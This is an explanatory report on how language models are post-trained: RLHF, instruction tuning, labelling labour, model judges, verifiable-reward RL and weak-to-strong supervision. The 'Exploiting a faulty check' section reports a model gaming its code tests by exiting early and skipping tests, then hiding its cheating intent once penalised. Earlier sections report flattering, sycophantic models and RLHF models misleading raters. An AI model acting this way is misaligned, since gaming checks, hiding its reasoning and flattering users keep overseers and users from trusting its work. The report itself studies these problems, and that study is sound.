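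The problem affects most estimates from historical data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* partly avoids it by comparing models within the same family, but it relies on very few models. Experiments avoid it altogether because the researchers choose the compute. The NanoGPT speedrun gave a rate of about 1.6 times a year with the data held fixed, and Patel and Han got a similar figure when the data could improve. These results make a rate as low as 1.1 seem unlikely, but they come from small models and can't confirm the much higher rates reported for recent leading ones.

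Another check is to compare models trained with similar compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, from 2025, scores far higher on MMLU than GPT-3, which took about as much compute to train. Epoch AI estimates from comparisons among OpenAI's models that training efficiency improves two- to fivefold a year. This is a useful middle estimate, though it depends on one test and includes any gains from training data that resembles the test.

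### Post-training in these estimates

No study in the table estimates a separate share for post-training. Ho and colleagues deliberately left it out by measuring only how well models predict text. Mertens and colleagues used test scores that include the effects of post-training, but they calculated compute from the number of parameters and training tokens. An improvement from post-training can therefore appear in their results as shared progress, a company's advantage or a peculiarity of one model.

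Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that reasoning models were as large an improvement as the Transformer on some benchmarks. If so, estimates based only on pre-training miss one of the largest recent gains. Researchers can't yet fit a reliable trend to post-training because developers publish too little about how much compute it uses. Anthropic once gave an informal figure of threefold a year, without explaining how it was calculated.

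Post-training also makes it harder to separate data from algorithms. Developers spend billions of dollars on data, including simulated workplaces and websites in which models practise tasks. Like a dataset, these environments give a model experience to learn from, but the model benefits only if its training method works and it already succeeds often enough to earn some reward. To divide the credit fairly, researchers would have to test different combinations of environments, training methods and base models, as Patel and Han did for pre-training.

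## What people still supply after pre-training: demonstrations and preferences

A base model continues whatever text it is given, so it often fails to do what a user asks. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions*, published in January 2022, gives the example of the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. A version of GPT-3 further trained on human feedback began its answer with "People went to the moon".

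GPT-3's continuation is a reasonable prediction, because on the web a sentence like this could easily come from a list of exercises, where the next line would be another exercise. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a similar case. When asked what a list in a short program was for, GPT-3 wrote four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from an exam. It did answer the question in about half of its attempts, so it had some of the necessary ability but didn't use it reliably.

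Few-shot prompting helps, but it requires users to write examples for every request. Developers instead change the model itself, using human demonstrations of good answers and human judgements about which answers are better.

### Learning from demonstrations

In instruction tuning, people write good answers to a varied set of requests, and the developer fine-tunes the base model on the requests and answers together. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but in these examples a helpful answer always follows the request, so the model learns to continue requests with answers.

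Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They chose people who did well on a screening test, which included spotting offensive or upsetting text. Customers seldom sent GPT-3 plain instructions at the time, so the contractors wrote most of the requests for this stage as well as the answers.

The researchers trained the model on these demonstrations for 16 passes. Its loss on held-out answers showed overfitting after the first pass, yet people preferred the answers of models that had trained for longer. Loss is a poor guide here because a helpful answer may use quite different words from the contractor's.

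### Learning from comparisons

Demonstrations show the model what to write but don't tell it which of its own answers are bad. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adds this information. The model writes several answers to the same request, and a person ranks them. The developer then trains a second network, the reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts people's choices:

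P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B)

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns their difference into a probability, so equal scores give 50%.

Suppose the model has written two explanations of the moon landing. Answer A is long and detailed, and the reward model scores it 1.2. Answer B is short and simple, and scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, so the reward model gives a 69% chance that a person will prefer A. But the labeller chooses B, because the explanation was for a six-year-old. The loss, calculated as in next-token prediction, is −log 0.31, or 1.17.

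Training now lowers A's score and raises B's. If one step moves each score by 0.345, A's becomes 0.855 and B's becomes 0.745. The predicted chance of B rises to 47%, and the loss falls to 0.75. In practice, each step changes the reward model's parameters, so the scores of similar answers to other requests change too.

In the last stage, the language model answers new requests, the reward model scores the answers, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to judge these answers individually. The reward model can be wrong, though, especially about answers unlike the ones people ranked, and the language model could learn to exploit its mistakes. The developer therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from the instruction-tuned model:

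reward after penalty = r − β × log(p_new / p_start)

Here p_new is the probability the model now gives its answer, p_start is the probability the instruction-tuned model gave it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If an answer scores 1.5 and has become 20 times as likely as at the start, a β of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.1 × log 20, or 0.3, so the reward is 1.2.

Even with the penalty, RLHF made OpenAI's models worse at some established tests, including SQuAD and translation from French. Mixing ordinary pre-training text into RLHF training reversed most of these declines, and worked better than strengthening the penalty.

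### InstructGPT

OpenAI called the resulting models InstructGPT. The table gives the amount of training data at each stage.

| Stage | Requests | What people supplied for each request |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 12,725 | A written answer |
| Reward model | 33,207 | A ranking of four to nine answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | Only the request itself, from a customer |

Labellers preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labellers chose InstructGPT 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 had a few-shot prompt. Workers who had not produced any of the training data had similar preferences.

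The small model was better than GPT-3 at giving people the kind of answer they wanted on requests like those OpenAI's customers sent, though it was not more knowledgeable. Some of the improvement went beyond style. On tasks where the answer should use only information from the request, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. But it was no less biased than GPT-3, and its output was less toxic only when it was prompted to be respectful.

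Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on two large collections of older language datasets, using about a million examples from each. InstructGPT was trained on only tens of thousands of examples of what users wanted, but labellers preferred it to these models 78% and 79% of the time. The older datasets consisted largely of tasks that are easy to score, such as classification and answering questions. Those tasks made up only about 18% of customers' requests, while more than half of the requests were for brainstorming or open-ended writing.

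### Rankings and pre-training tokens

GPT-3 was pre-trained on 300 billion tokens, or about 9 million for every ranking that people supplied for InstructGPT. Each ranking covers between 6 and 36 pairs of answers. Even if every ranking covered 36 pairs, there would be only about 1.2 million pairs, or one for every 250,000 pre-training tokens. The answers that people wrote as demonstrations averaged about 43 tokens and totalled roughly 550,000 tokens.

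The rankings also hold little information. Nine answers can be ordered in 362,880 ways, so one ranking gives about 18 bits. All the rankings together come to less than 100 kilobytes, about the size of a long magazine article. They could teach a model which of the many kinds of text it already knew how to write was right for an assistant, but they could not have taught it English, history or programming.

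The extra computation was also small. Not counting the reward model, instruction tuning and reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% of the compute used to train GPT-3.

### Does post-training add abilities or bring them out?

*LIMA* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed the "superficial alignment hypothesis", which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pre-training, and that post-training teaches it which style or format to use with people. If so, a few good examples should be enough for post-training.

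They tested this on LLaMA, a base model from Meta with 65 billion parameters, using only 1,000 examples and no reinforcement learning. They took 750 from popular posts on Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit, wrote 200 themselves in a consistent style, and took 50 from an existing collection of tasks. The examples totalled about 750,000 tokens.

Crowd workers then compared the resulting model, LIMA, with other systems on 300 requests. They judged LIMA's answer at least as good as that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with RLHF, in 65% of cases. The figure was 58% against Google's Bard and 43% against GPT-4. LIMA also generally did better than the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 less carefully chosen examples.

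In tests on a smaller model, filtering the examples for quality and using more varied requests both improved the answers, while adding more examples of the same kind had little effect. Adding 30 conversations written by hand to the training data greatly improved LIMA's ability to hold a dialogue. These results are good evidence that a strong base model can learn to act as an assistant from very little data.

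These results are weaker evidence for the rest of the hypothesis. The percentages include ties, so people preferred GPT-4's answer in 57% of cases. Crowd workers choosing between two answers may also miss differences in accuracy or reasoning. Some behaviour was not reliable after so few examples. LIMA was trained on 13 examples of how to handle harmful requests, and it responded safely to only six of ten requests with malicious intent.

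*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) similarly criticises earlier studies for showing that simple methods can reproduce part of the effect of post-training, but not how much of the total effect is superficial. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (Raghavendra and colleagues, 2024) tested the hypothesis on benchmarks with definite answers. A handful of examples mostly changed the style of a model's answers, while its scores in mathematics and programming kept rising as the researchers added more examples. Some of those researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells such examples, but the result also fits the large gains developers have since got from post-training reasoning models.

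Part of the dispute is about definitions. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) points out that nobody had defined "knowledge" or "capabilities" precisely, and that supporters relied on three different kinds of evidence: adapting models with few examples, by changing few parameters, or with a well-designed prompt alone. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 of 100 attempts, and in 90 of 100 after post-training. A supporter can say that post-training made an existing ability reliable, while a critic can say that it created a new one. Either way, post-training has made the model much more useful to someone who needs the problem solved.

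LIMA's result therefore holds best for tone, format and following simple instructions. It doesn't show that 1,000 examples are enough for a model to do difficult professional work, and developers' spending suggests they don't think so.

### From cheap labels to paid specialists

As chatbots improved, ordinary crowd workers could teach them less. Developers now pay doctors, lawyers, programmers and writers to produce demonstrations, judge answers and write detailed marking criteria. Ifeng's *Their new job is teaching AI to replace them* (2026), a report in Chinese, explains that a computer can test whether a program runs, but no such test exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement. AI companies have paid billions of dollars for professionals to define good work in these fields.

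The suppliers have grown quickly. Surge AI, whose revenue Epoch AI puts at over $1 billion, now has large competitors. One of them, Mercor, began in 2023 as a recruitment service and moved into training data when AI developers asked it to find experts. *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Qiezi, 2026), a Chinese article relaying reporting by The Information, puts Mercor's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $614 million, up 70% on a year earlier. About 91% came from companies that build AI models, and Mercor paid about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

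Mercor's revenue reached an annual rate of $2 billion in June. Inc. Russia, citing TechCrunch, reports annual rates of over $1 billion for Handshake and $500 million for Micro1, whose rate was $100 million eight months earlier. These figures mostly come from leaks or from the companies themselves, and they include the money paid to workers. Innodata, a smaller supplier, publishes its accounts because it is publicly traded. Its revenue was $90.1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up 54%, according to International Business Times' *Innodata (INOD) Stock Surges 25% on Massive AI Data Wins* (2026).

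The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, an average of roughly $133 each. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* gives maximum hourly rates of $45 for a video editor, $150 for a poet and $250 for a dermatologist.

Good hourly pay doesn't make the work secure. Ifeng describes a writer, given the pseudonym Katya, who had lost her marketing work to AI. At Mercor she joined several hundred people writing sample requests, ideal answers and marking criteria, without being told which company's model they were training. She liked the work and the pay, but Mercor paused the project two days after she started and cancelled it a few days later. Her next offer came on a Sunday evening, with an introductory meeting 45 minutes after she signed the contract. Mercor also required her to install monitoring software.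 Most of the workers in the report asked for pseudonyms because they feared retaliation.

Low-paid labelling has continued alongside this market. In AFP's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), Oskarina Fuentes, a Venezuelan in Colombia who works for five platforms, says she earns 5 to 25 US cents per task. Ephantus Kanyugi, vice-president of an 800-member association of data labellers in Nairobi, describes outlining wounds in photographs of dead bodies all day with no mental-health support.

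Workers in the United States have sued Scale AI over unpaid wages, their status as contractors and exposure to traumatic material. Some said they had to talk to a chatbot about suicide and murder. Scale AI declined to discuss the cases but told AFP that it warns workers about sensitive content, lets them stop at any time, and pays at least the local minimum wage. The claim about pay is hard to reconcile with AFP's report that Remotasks, a Scale AI subsidiary, pays about one cent for tasks that can take hours.

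### Errors in human judgement

People often disagree about which answer is better. The labellers who trained InstructGPT agreed with each other 73% of the time, when choosing at random would give 50%. If every comparison were equally difficult and each labeller judged independently, 73% agreement would mean that each one chose the less popular answer about one time in six. ImageNet had used votes to settle its labels, but OpenAI usually had only one person judge each comparison to save money, so there was no vote to correct such choices.

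Some disagreement reflects real differences in taste that more votes would not remove, but a single reward model still has to represent one set of preferences. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that their model's preferences came from a small group of mostly English-speaking contractors in the United States and Southeast Asia, following OpenAI's instructions. The researchers had told labellers to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and they suspected that this had unintentionally made InstructGPT hedge too much. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it began by saying that nobody could accurately predict the result.

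*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma and colleagues, 2023) analysed human comparisons and found that people were also more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's stated views. They sometimes chose a well-written answer that agreed with the user's mistake over a correct one. A reward model trained on such choices learns the same bias. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, because it had become excessively flattering. The company later said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened other signals that had kept flattery in check.

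The most serious errors are the ones a rater can't detect. InstructGPT's answer to the question about the list in the program was fluent and confident, and looked far better than GPT-3's multiple-choice options. But the explanation was slightly wrong, and a labeller who couldn't program could not have known. OpenAI generally told labellers to skip requests outside their expertise, which avoids some bad judgements but leaves those subjects with less feedback.

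Training can make this worse, because a convincing wrong answer earns the same reward as a correct one. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen and colleagues gave people limited time to check models' answers to reading questions and programming problems. After RLHF, the models were no better at the tasks, but people accepted more of their wrong answers.

Specialists with enough time can catch more of these mistakes if they do the checking themselves. A Mercor spokeswoman told Mint that the company had caught some contractors using AI to write their critiques of AI.

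## Replacing human judgement with automatic checks and model feedback

Reinforcement learning can require judgements on millions of answers, far more than specialists could read. Developers have therefore left much of the judging to other models or to programs that check answers automatically.

### A model as the judge

RLHF needs tens of thousands of human comparisons to train its reward model. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tried to teach a model to avoid harmful answers without having people compare answers for harmfulness. They wrote 16 principles in ordinary English. One was to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

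The researchers began with an assistant trained only to be helpful. When a user asked how to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They told it to criticise its answer according to a randomly chosen principle and then rewrite it. The new version advised against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. They repeated the criticism and rewriting four times for each of 182,831 requests, about three-quarters of them written by a model. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers and ordinary helpful ones.

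In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each request, and another model, the judge, chose the better one according to a principle. The researchers used the judge's probabilities as labels, so if the judge gave answer A 70%, the reward model learned to predict a 70% preference for A. This worked much better than treating every choice as certain. The researchers also added 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, which made up over 40% of the total. People also supplied the principles and the examples in the judge's prompt. The rest of the training followed RLHF.

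Crowd workers rated the resulting models as significantly less harmful than models trained on human labels for harm. The test slightly favoured the new method because Bai and colleagues had told these workers to prefer an explanation to an evasive refusal, while the workers who labelled the older training data had no such instruction and often rewarded refusals. Some of the improvement may therefore come from clearer instructions, not from the model's judgement. But the new method also makes instructions much cheaper to clarify, since a developer can rewrite a principle without paying for new labels.

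When training went on too long, the models became preachy and added phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to hostile requests. The reward model scored such language highly, so further reinforcement learning made the models use it too often. A model used as a judge can also miss the same errors as the model it judges. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that model judges gave higher scores to models similar to themselves, and that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved.

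### Learning from a group of attempts

A program can check some answers without a judge, by comparing them with a known answer or, for code, by running tests. Researchers call training on these checks "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards".

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, used a method called group relative policy optimisation. Their model wrote 16 attempts at each question, and the method compared each attempt's reward with the rest of its group:

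advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and get a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct attempt has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.58.

Training then adjusts the parameters to raise this quantity, averaged over the 16 attempts:

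(p_new / p_old) × advantage

Here p_old is the probability the model assigned to the attempt when writing it, and p_new is the probability it assigns now. At the start every ratio is 1, so the positive and negative advantages cancel and the average is zero. If an update makes each correct attempt 10% more likely and each wrong one 2% less likely, the average rises to 0.05. The full formula also limits how much a change in probability can count and, as in RLHF, includes a small penalty for moving away from an earlier version of the model. DeepSeek replaced that earlier version every 400 steps, so the model could still move far from its starting point.

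The next table shows how the advantages depend on the number of correct attempts.

| Correct attempts out of 16 | Advantage of each correct attempt | Advantage of each wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | – |

Training strongly reinforces a rare success, but the model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. The model therefore has to solve a problem at least occasionally before it can learn from it.

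The reward also applies to a whole attempt, including any mistakes made before reaching a right answer. Guo and colleagues tried rewarding individual reasoning steps but found it hard to define a step or to check one automatically. A model that scored the steps could also have been exploited.

### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

Guo and colleagues applied this method to DeepSeek-V3's base model without demonstrations of how to solve the problems. The resulting model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, earned rewards for correct answers and for setting out its reasoning in the required format. In each of 10,400 training steps, it tried 32 questions 16 times each, making about 5.3 million attempts in total. By comparison, people had supplied about 33,000 rankings for InstructGPT.

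The model's average score on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each problem raised this to 86.7%. Its answers grew longer during training, and it went back over its work more often. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent. Both its scores and the length of its answers jumped after step 8,200, when the researchers doubled the maximum length to 65,536 tokens.

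The AIME 2024 problems were public when DeepSeek collected V3's training text, and its filter for test questions could have missed reworded copies. But R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on problems from China's 2024 national high-school olympiad, held after the training text's July 2024 cut-off, so memorised answers can't explain most of the model's ability.

R1-Zero still depended heavily on pre-training. Guo and colleagues note that V3's 14.8 trillion tokens of pre-training text contained a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select from. Two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, did not improve meaningfully on AIME and became repetitive as their answers grew longer. The reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took about 101,000 chip-hours, roughly 4% of what V3's training took.

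Some of the web pages in V3's training text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some of its reasoning from them. To test this, the researchers used Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba had released before OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1. After reinforcement learning, it scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's own post-trained version. The method can therefore work without reasoning learned from OpenAI's models, at least when the base model is already strong in mathematics. The gain was much smaller than R1-Zero's, however.

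R1-Zero mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning and was weak at general writing. To make the released model, DeepSeek-R1, the developers added thousands of readable worked solutions, which people had helped to rewrite and check, then about 800,000 further training examples and reward models for helpfulness and safety. These additions mostly made the model more pleasant to use and broadened what it did well. On AlpacaEval, where another model judges answers to everyday requests, the score rose from 24.7% for R1-Zero to 87.6% for R1, while the AIME score rose only from 77.9% to 79.8%.

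### New abilities or more reliable ones

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued that verifiable rewards make a base model's existing solutions more likely without giving it new ones. They measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

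An invented test of two problems shows how the average score can rise while the model loses the ability to solve one of them.

| | Base model | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of solving problem A on one attempt | 10% | 90% |
| Chance of solving problem B on one attempt | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt | 6% | 45% |
| Average with 128 attempts | 96% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models they started from did better with tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9 percentage points more than its trained version when both had 128 attempts per problem. In another experiment, training raised single-attempt accuracy on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, but the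 share the model could solve in 256 attempts fell.

With so many attempts, a model might guess the right answer. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve in GSM8K, the school-level test. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Guessing is also unlikely to explain the programming results, since a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

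Distillation had a different effect. A small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's written solutions beat its base model however many attempts each was given. The small model could therefore learn to solve problems that reinforcement learning hadn't enabled it to solve.

Other experiments suggest that the result depends on how developers train the model. *ProRL* (Liu and colleagues, 2025), from Nvidia, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters for more than 2,000 steps on a wide range of tasks. The trained model solved some kinds of problem that the starting model had failed however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the starting model had been weakest. But the starting model had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions, so the experiment didn't test reinforcement learning on a pure base model.

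*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) used artificial reasoning problems so that the researchers could control what a model had seen in pre-training. Reinforcement learning extended the model's abilities only when the problems were at the edge of what it could already do. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that training can add abilities the base model lacks, if the problems come in a suitable order.

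These findings fit the way the group update is calculated, since problems that are too hard give no signal. Yue and colleagues' evidence is strong for the openly available models they tested, which had at most 32 billion parameters. They left open whether a model trained for much longer could overtake the base model, so their result doesn't show what the largest developers achieve with far more computation.

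### Ten times the pre-training compute

Even if reinforcement learning mainly makes existing abilities reliable, it can still save a lot of pre-training, as it probably did for GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (August 2025) estimated the saving for o1 by fitting a curve to the scores and training compute of OpenAI's earlier models. It estimated that GPT-4o, the likely predecessor of o1, would have needed about nine times as much pre-training to match o1's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

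For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic reasoning model, estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, with a central figure of about ten. They assume the model was the earlier Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. Epoch AI attributed roughly equal shares of the gain to the training and to the longer answers, so a tenfold gain would be about threefold from each. The model writes 10 to 20 times as many tokens when it reasons at length, and users pay for that extra computation with every question.

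Only about 10% of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement. One was GeoBench, where a model guesses where a photograph was taken. But most benchmarks have clear right answers, which makes them easier to train for than much real work. OpenAI reportedly found little improvement in personal writing and editing when it compared an early version of o1 with GPT-4o.

### The people who build the checks

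An automatic check saves people from judging each attempt, but people still have to supply the problem and the check. Guo and colleagues used 26,000 mathematics questions with known answers, many from exams and competitions. They left out proofs because these are hard to check automatically.

Their programming problems included 7,655 from two contest websites. These sites keep their full test cases private, so the researchers had an earlier model write new tests, then checked them against programs that contestants had submitted. A test was faulty if it rejected a correct program, and the most useful tests caught programs with known mistakes. The model-written tests therefore still relied on work by thousands of programmers.

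Developers now also train models in simulated workplaces, known as reinforcement-learning environments. In January 2026 Barber and Denain published the results of interviews with 18 people from AI developers and from startups that build these environments. In one kind, a model uses a copy of a website such as Airbnb to find the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates, and a program called a grader checks its answer. Other environments copy spreadsheets, financial terminals or company databases.

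A simple copy of a website costs around $20,000, and one interviewee had seen prices of around $300,000 for a good copy of a complex product such as Slack. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 each. A developer may spend more on training with a task than on buying it, since the startup Mechanize estimates that training uses about $2,400 of computation per task. Buying cheap tasks that teach the model nothing can therefore waste more money than it saves.

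Task builders also have to get the difficulty right. Several interviewees wanted the model to succeed in at least 2–3% of its attempts. At a 2% success rate, a group of 16 attempts has a 28% chance of containing a success, while a group of 64 has a 73% chance. Once the model solves a task about 70% of the time, the developer might replace the task with a harder one. One interviewee said that tasks the model never solved could become learnable after it trained on easier ones.

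The interviewees found it easier to hire experts than to manage them. Contractors need to know the subject and have a good sense of which tasks are difficult for current models, and supervisors have to make sure contractors aren't using a language model to do the work. Most of the human effort has shifted from judging answers to designing tasks, so one person's mistake can affect thousands of attempts.

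### Exploiting a faulty check

Interviewees told Barber and Denain that their main worry was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward without doing the task. For instance, a model asked to repair a program may find a later version of the code that already contains the repair. Reward hacking can start without any plan to cheat. If one of 16 attempts happens to find a loophole and the other 15 fail, that attempt gets the full advantage of +3.87, and training makes the model more likely to use the loophole again.

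*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes how a reasoning model learned to get around the tests used to check its code. OpenAI researchers were training the model on programming tasks. It learned to end the program before all the tests had run, with an exit code that meant success. It also learned to make the testing software skip tests. Both tricks spread during training because they worked on many tasks, and the researchers had to fix the training environment.

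The model often wrote in its reasoning that it intended to cheat, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch it. When Baker and colleagues penalised such thoughts during training, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating. A developer who bases part of the reward on a model's reasoning can therefore lose a useful way of finding faulty checks.

Model judges are open to the same problem. To train R1's reward model for helpfulness, Guo and colleagues used DeepSeek-V3 to compare pairs of answers. It judged each pair four times, with the answers in random order so that it wouldn't favour whichever came first, and they kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. But in one training run, the reward kept rising while the model being trained got worse at programming contests. They used this kind of reward only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps.

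### Supervising a model that knows more

Automatic checks don't cover questions such as whether a research plan is sound, and people may be unable to judge a plan from a model that knows more than they do. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns and colleagues at OpenAI studied this problem by letting a small model play the part of the human supervisor:

1. They fine-tuned the small model on correct labels for a task.
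2. The small model labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
3. They fine-tuned a much larger model on those flawed labels.
4. They compared it with a copy of the larger model trained on correct labels.

They measured success by the share of the performance gap that the larger model recovered:

gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (student with correct labels − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75%, and the student trained on correct labels 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that only copied its supervisor would also score 60% and recover none of it.

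When trained on labels from a supervisor at about the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically recovered around half of the gap on a collection of standard language tasks. It recovered nearly 80% when the researchers changed the loss to let it keep its own confident predictions where they conflicted with the labels. GPT-4 could do this because it had learned much of what it needed in pre-training, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do.

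The method worked much less well for predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to the training of real assistants. There the student usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Burns and colleagues also noted that their experiment may be easier than the real problem in two ways. GPT-4's pre-training text contained many examples of people doing similar tasks, and such examples may not exist for abilities beyond human level. Future models may also be very good at predicting human mistakes, and so might copy their supervisors' errors more faithfully than GPT-4 copied a small model's. Goel and colleagues later found that students gained more when they differed more from their supervisors, so similarity between models could also limit the method.

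Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) went further in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* and used no outside labels. Their method starts with a few random labels, then gradually adds and changes others to find a set that fits together according to the model itself. A set scores higher if the model can predict each label well from the rest, and lower if it contains contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the resulting labels.

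On tests of checking mathematics, recognising common misconceptions and judging helpfulness, the method worked about as well as training on the datasets' official labels, and better than training on crowd workers' labels. It also reached about 80% accuracy at guessing a blogger's gender from a post, where people reach about 60%. A reward model trained this way scored 75.0% on a standard benchmark, compared with 72.2% for one trained on human labels.

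However, labels can be consistent with each other and still be wrong, or answer a different question from the one the developer intended. The researchers demonstrated this with an invented preference for poems that mention the sun, which the method couldn't find because nothing in pre-training would make a model sort poems that way. The search also has to fit many examples into the model's prompt at once, so it isn't suited to long documents. The method can bring out a concept that a model already has, but people still need a way to check that it has found the right one.

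### Learning from experience

David Silver, who led DeepMind's work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They thought developers had used, or soon would use, most of the high-quality human data that could improve a strong model. Human text also can't contain discoveries that nobody has made yet. And if people judge a plan without trying it, they may reject a good idea because they don't understand it.

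Silver and Sutton wanted rewards to come from measurable effects in the world. A health assistant could learn from a user's heart rate and sleep over several months, and a science assistant from the measured properties of a new material. Their main example was AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people. It then produced a hundred million more using a program that checks each step of a proof.

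Yue and colleagues share some of this hope, and suggest that training over many rounds of interaction with an environment might produce the new strategies that they didn't find. The main difficulty is starting such learning. AlphaGo Zero could begin with random moves because it played against itself, so every game had a winning side to learn from. But a language model with random parameters has only about a 1 in 10⁴⁷ chance of producing a particular ten-token answer from a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so no group of attempts would contain a success to reinforce.

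Pre-training on text gets around this by giving the model a reasonable chance of success from the start. V3's base model could already solve 15.6% of AIME problems, and at that rate a group of 16 attempts has a 93% chance of including at least one success. AlphaProof also began with a pre-trained language model. Silver and Sutton's argument is therefore more convincing about how models could go beyond human knowledge than about how they reach that point. Their proposal also needs a reliable measure of success, which would take months to obtain in many of their real-world examples, whereas a program can check a sum in a fraction of a second.
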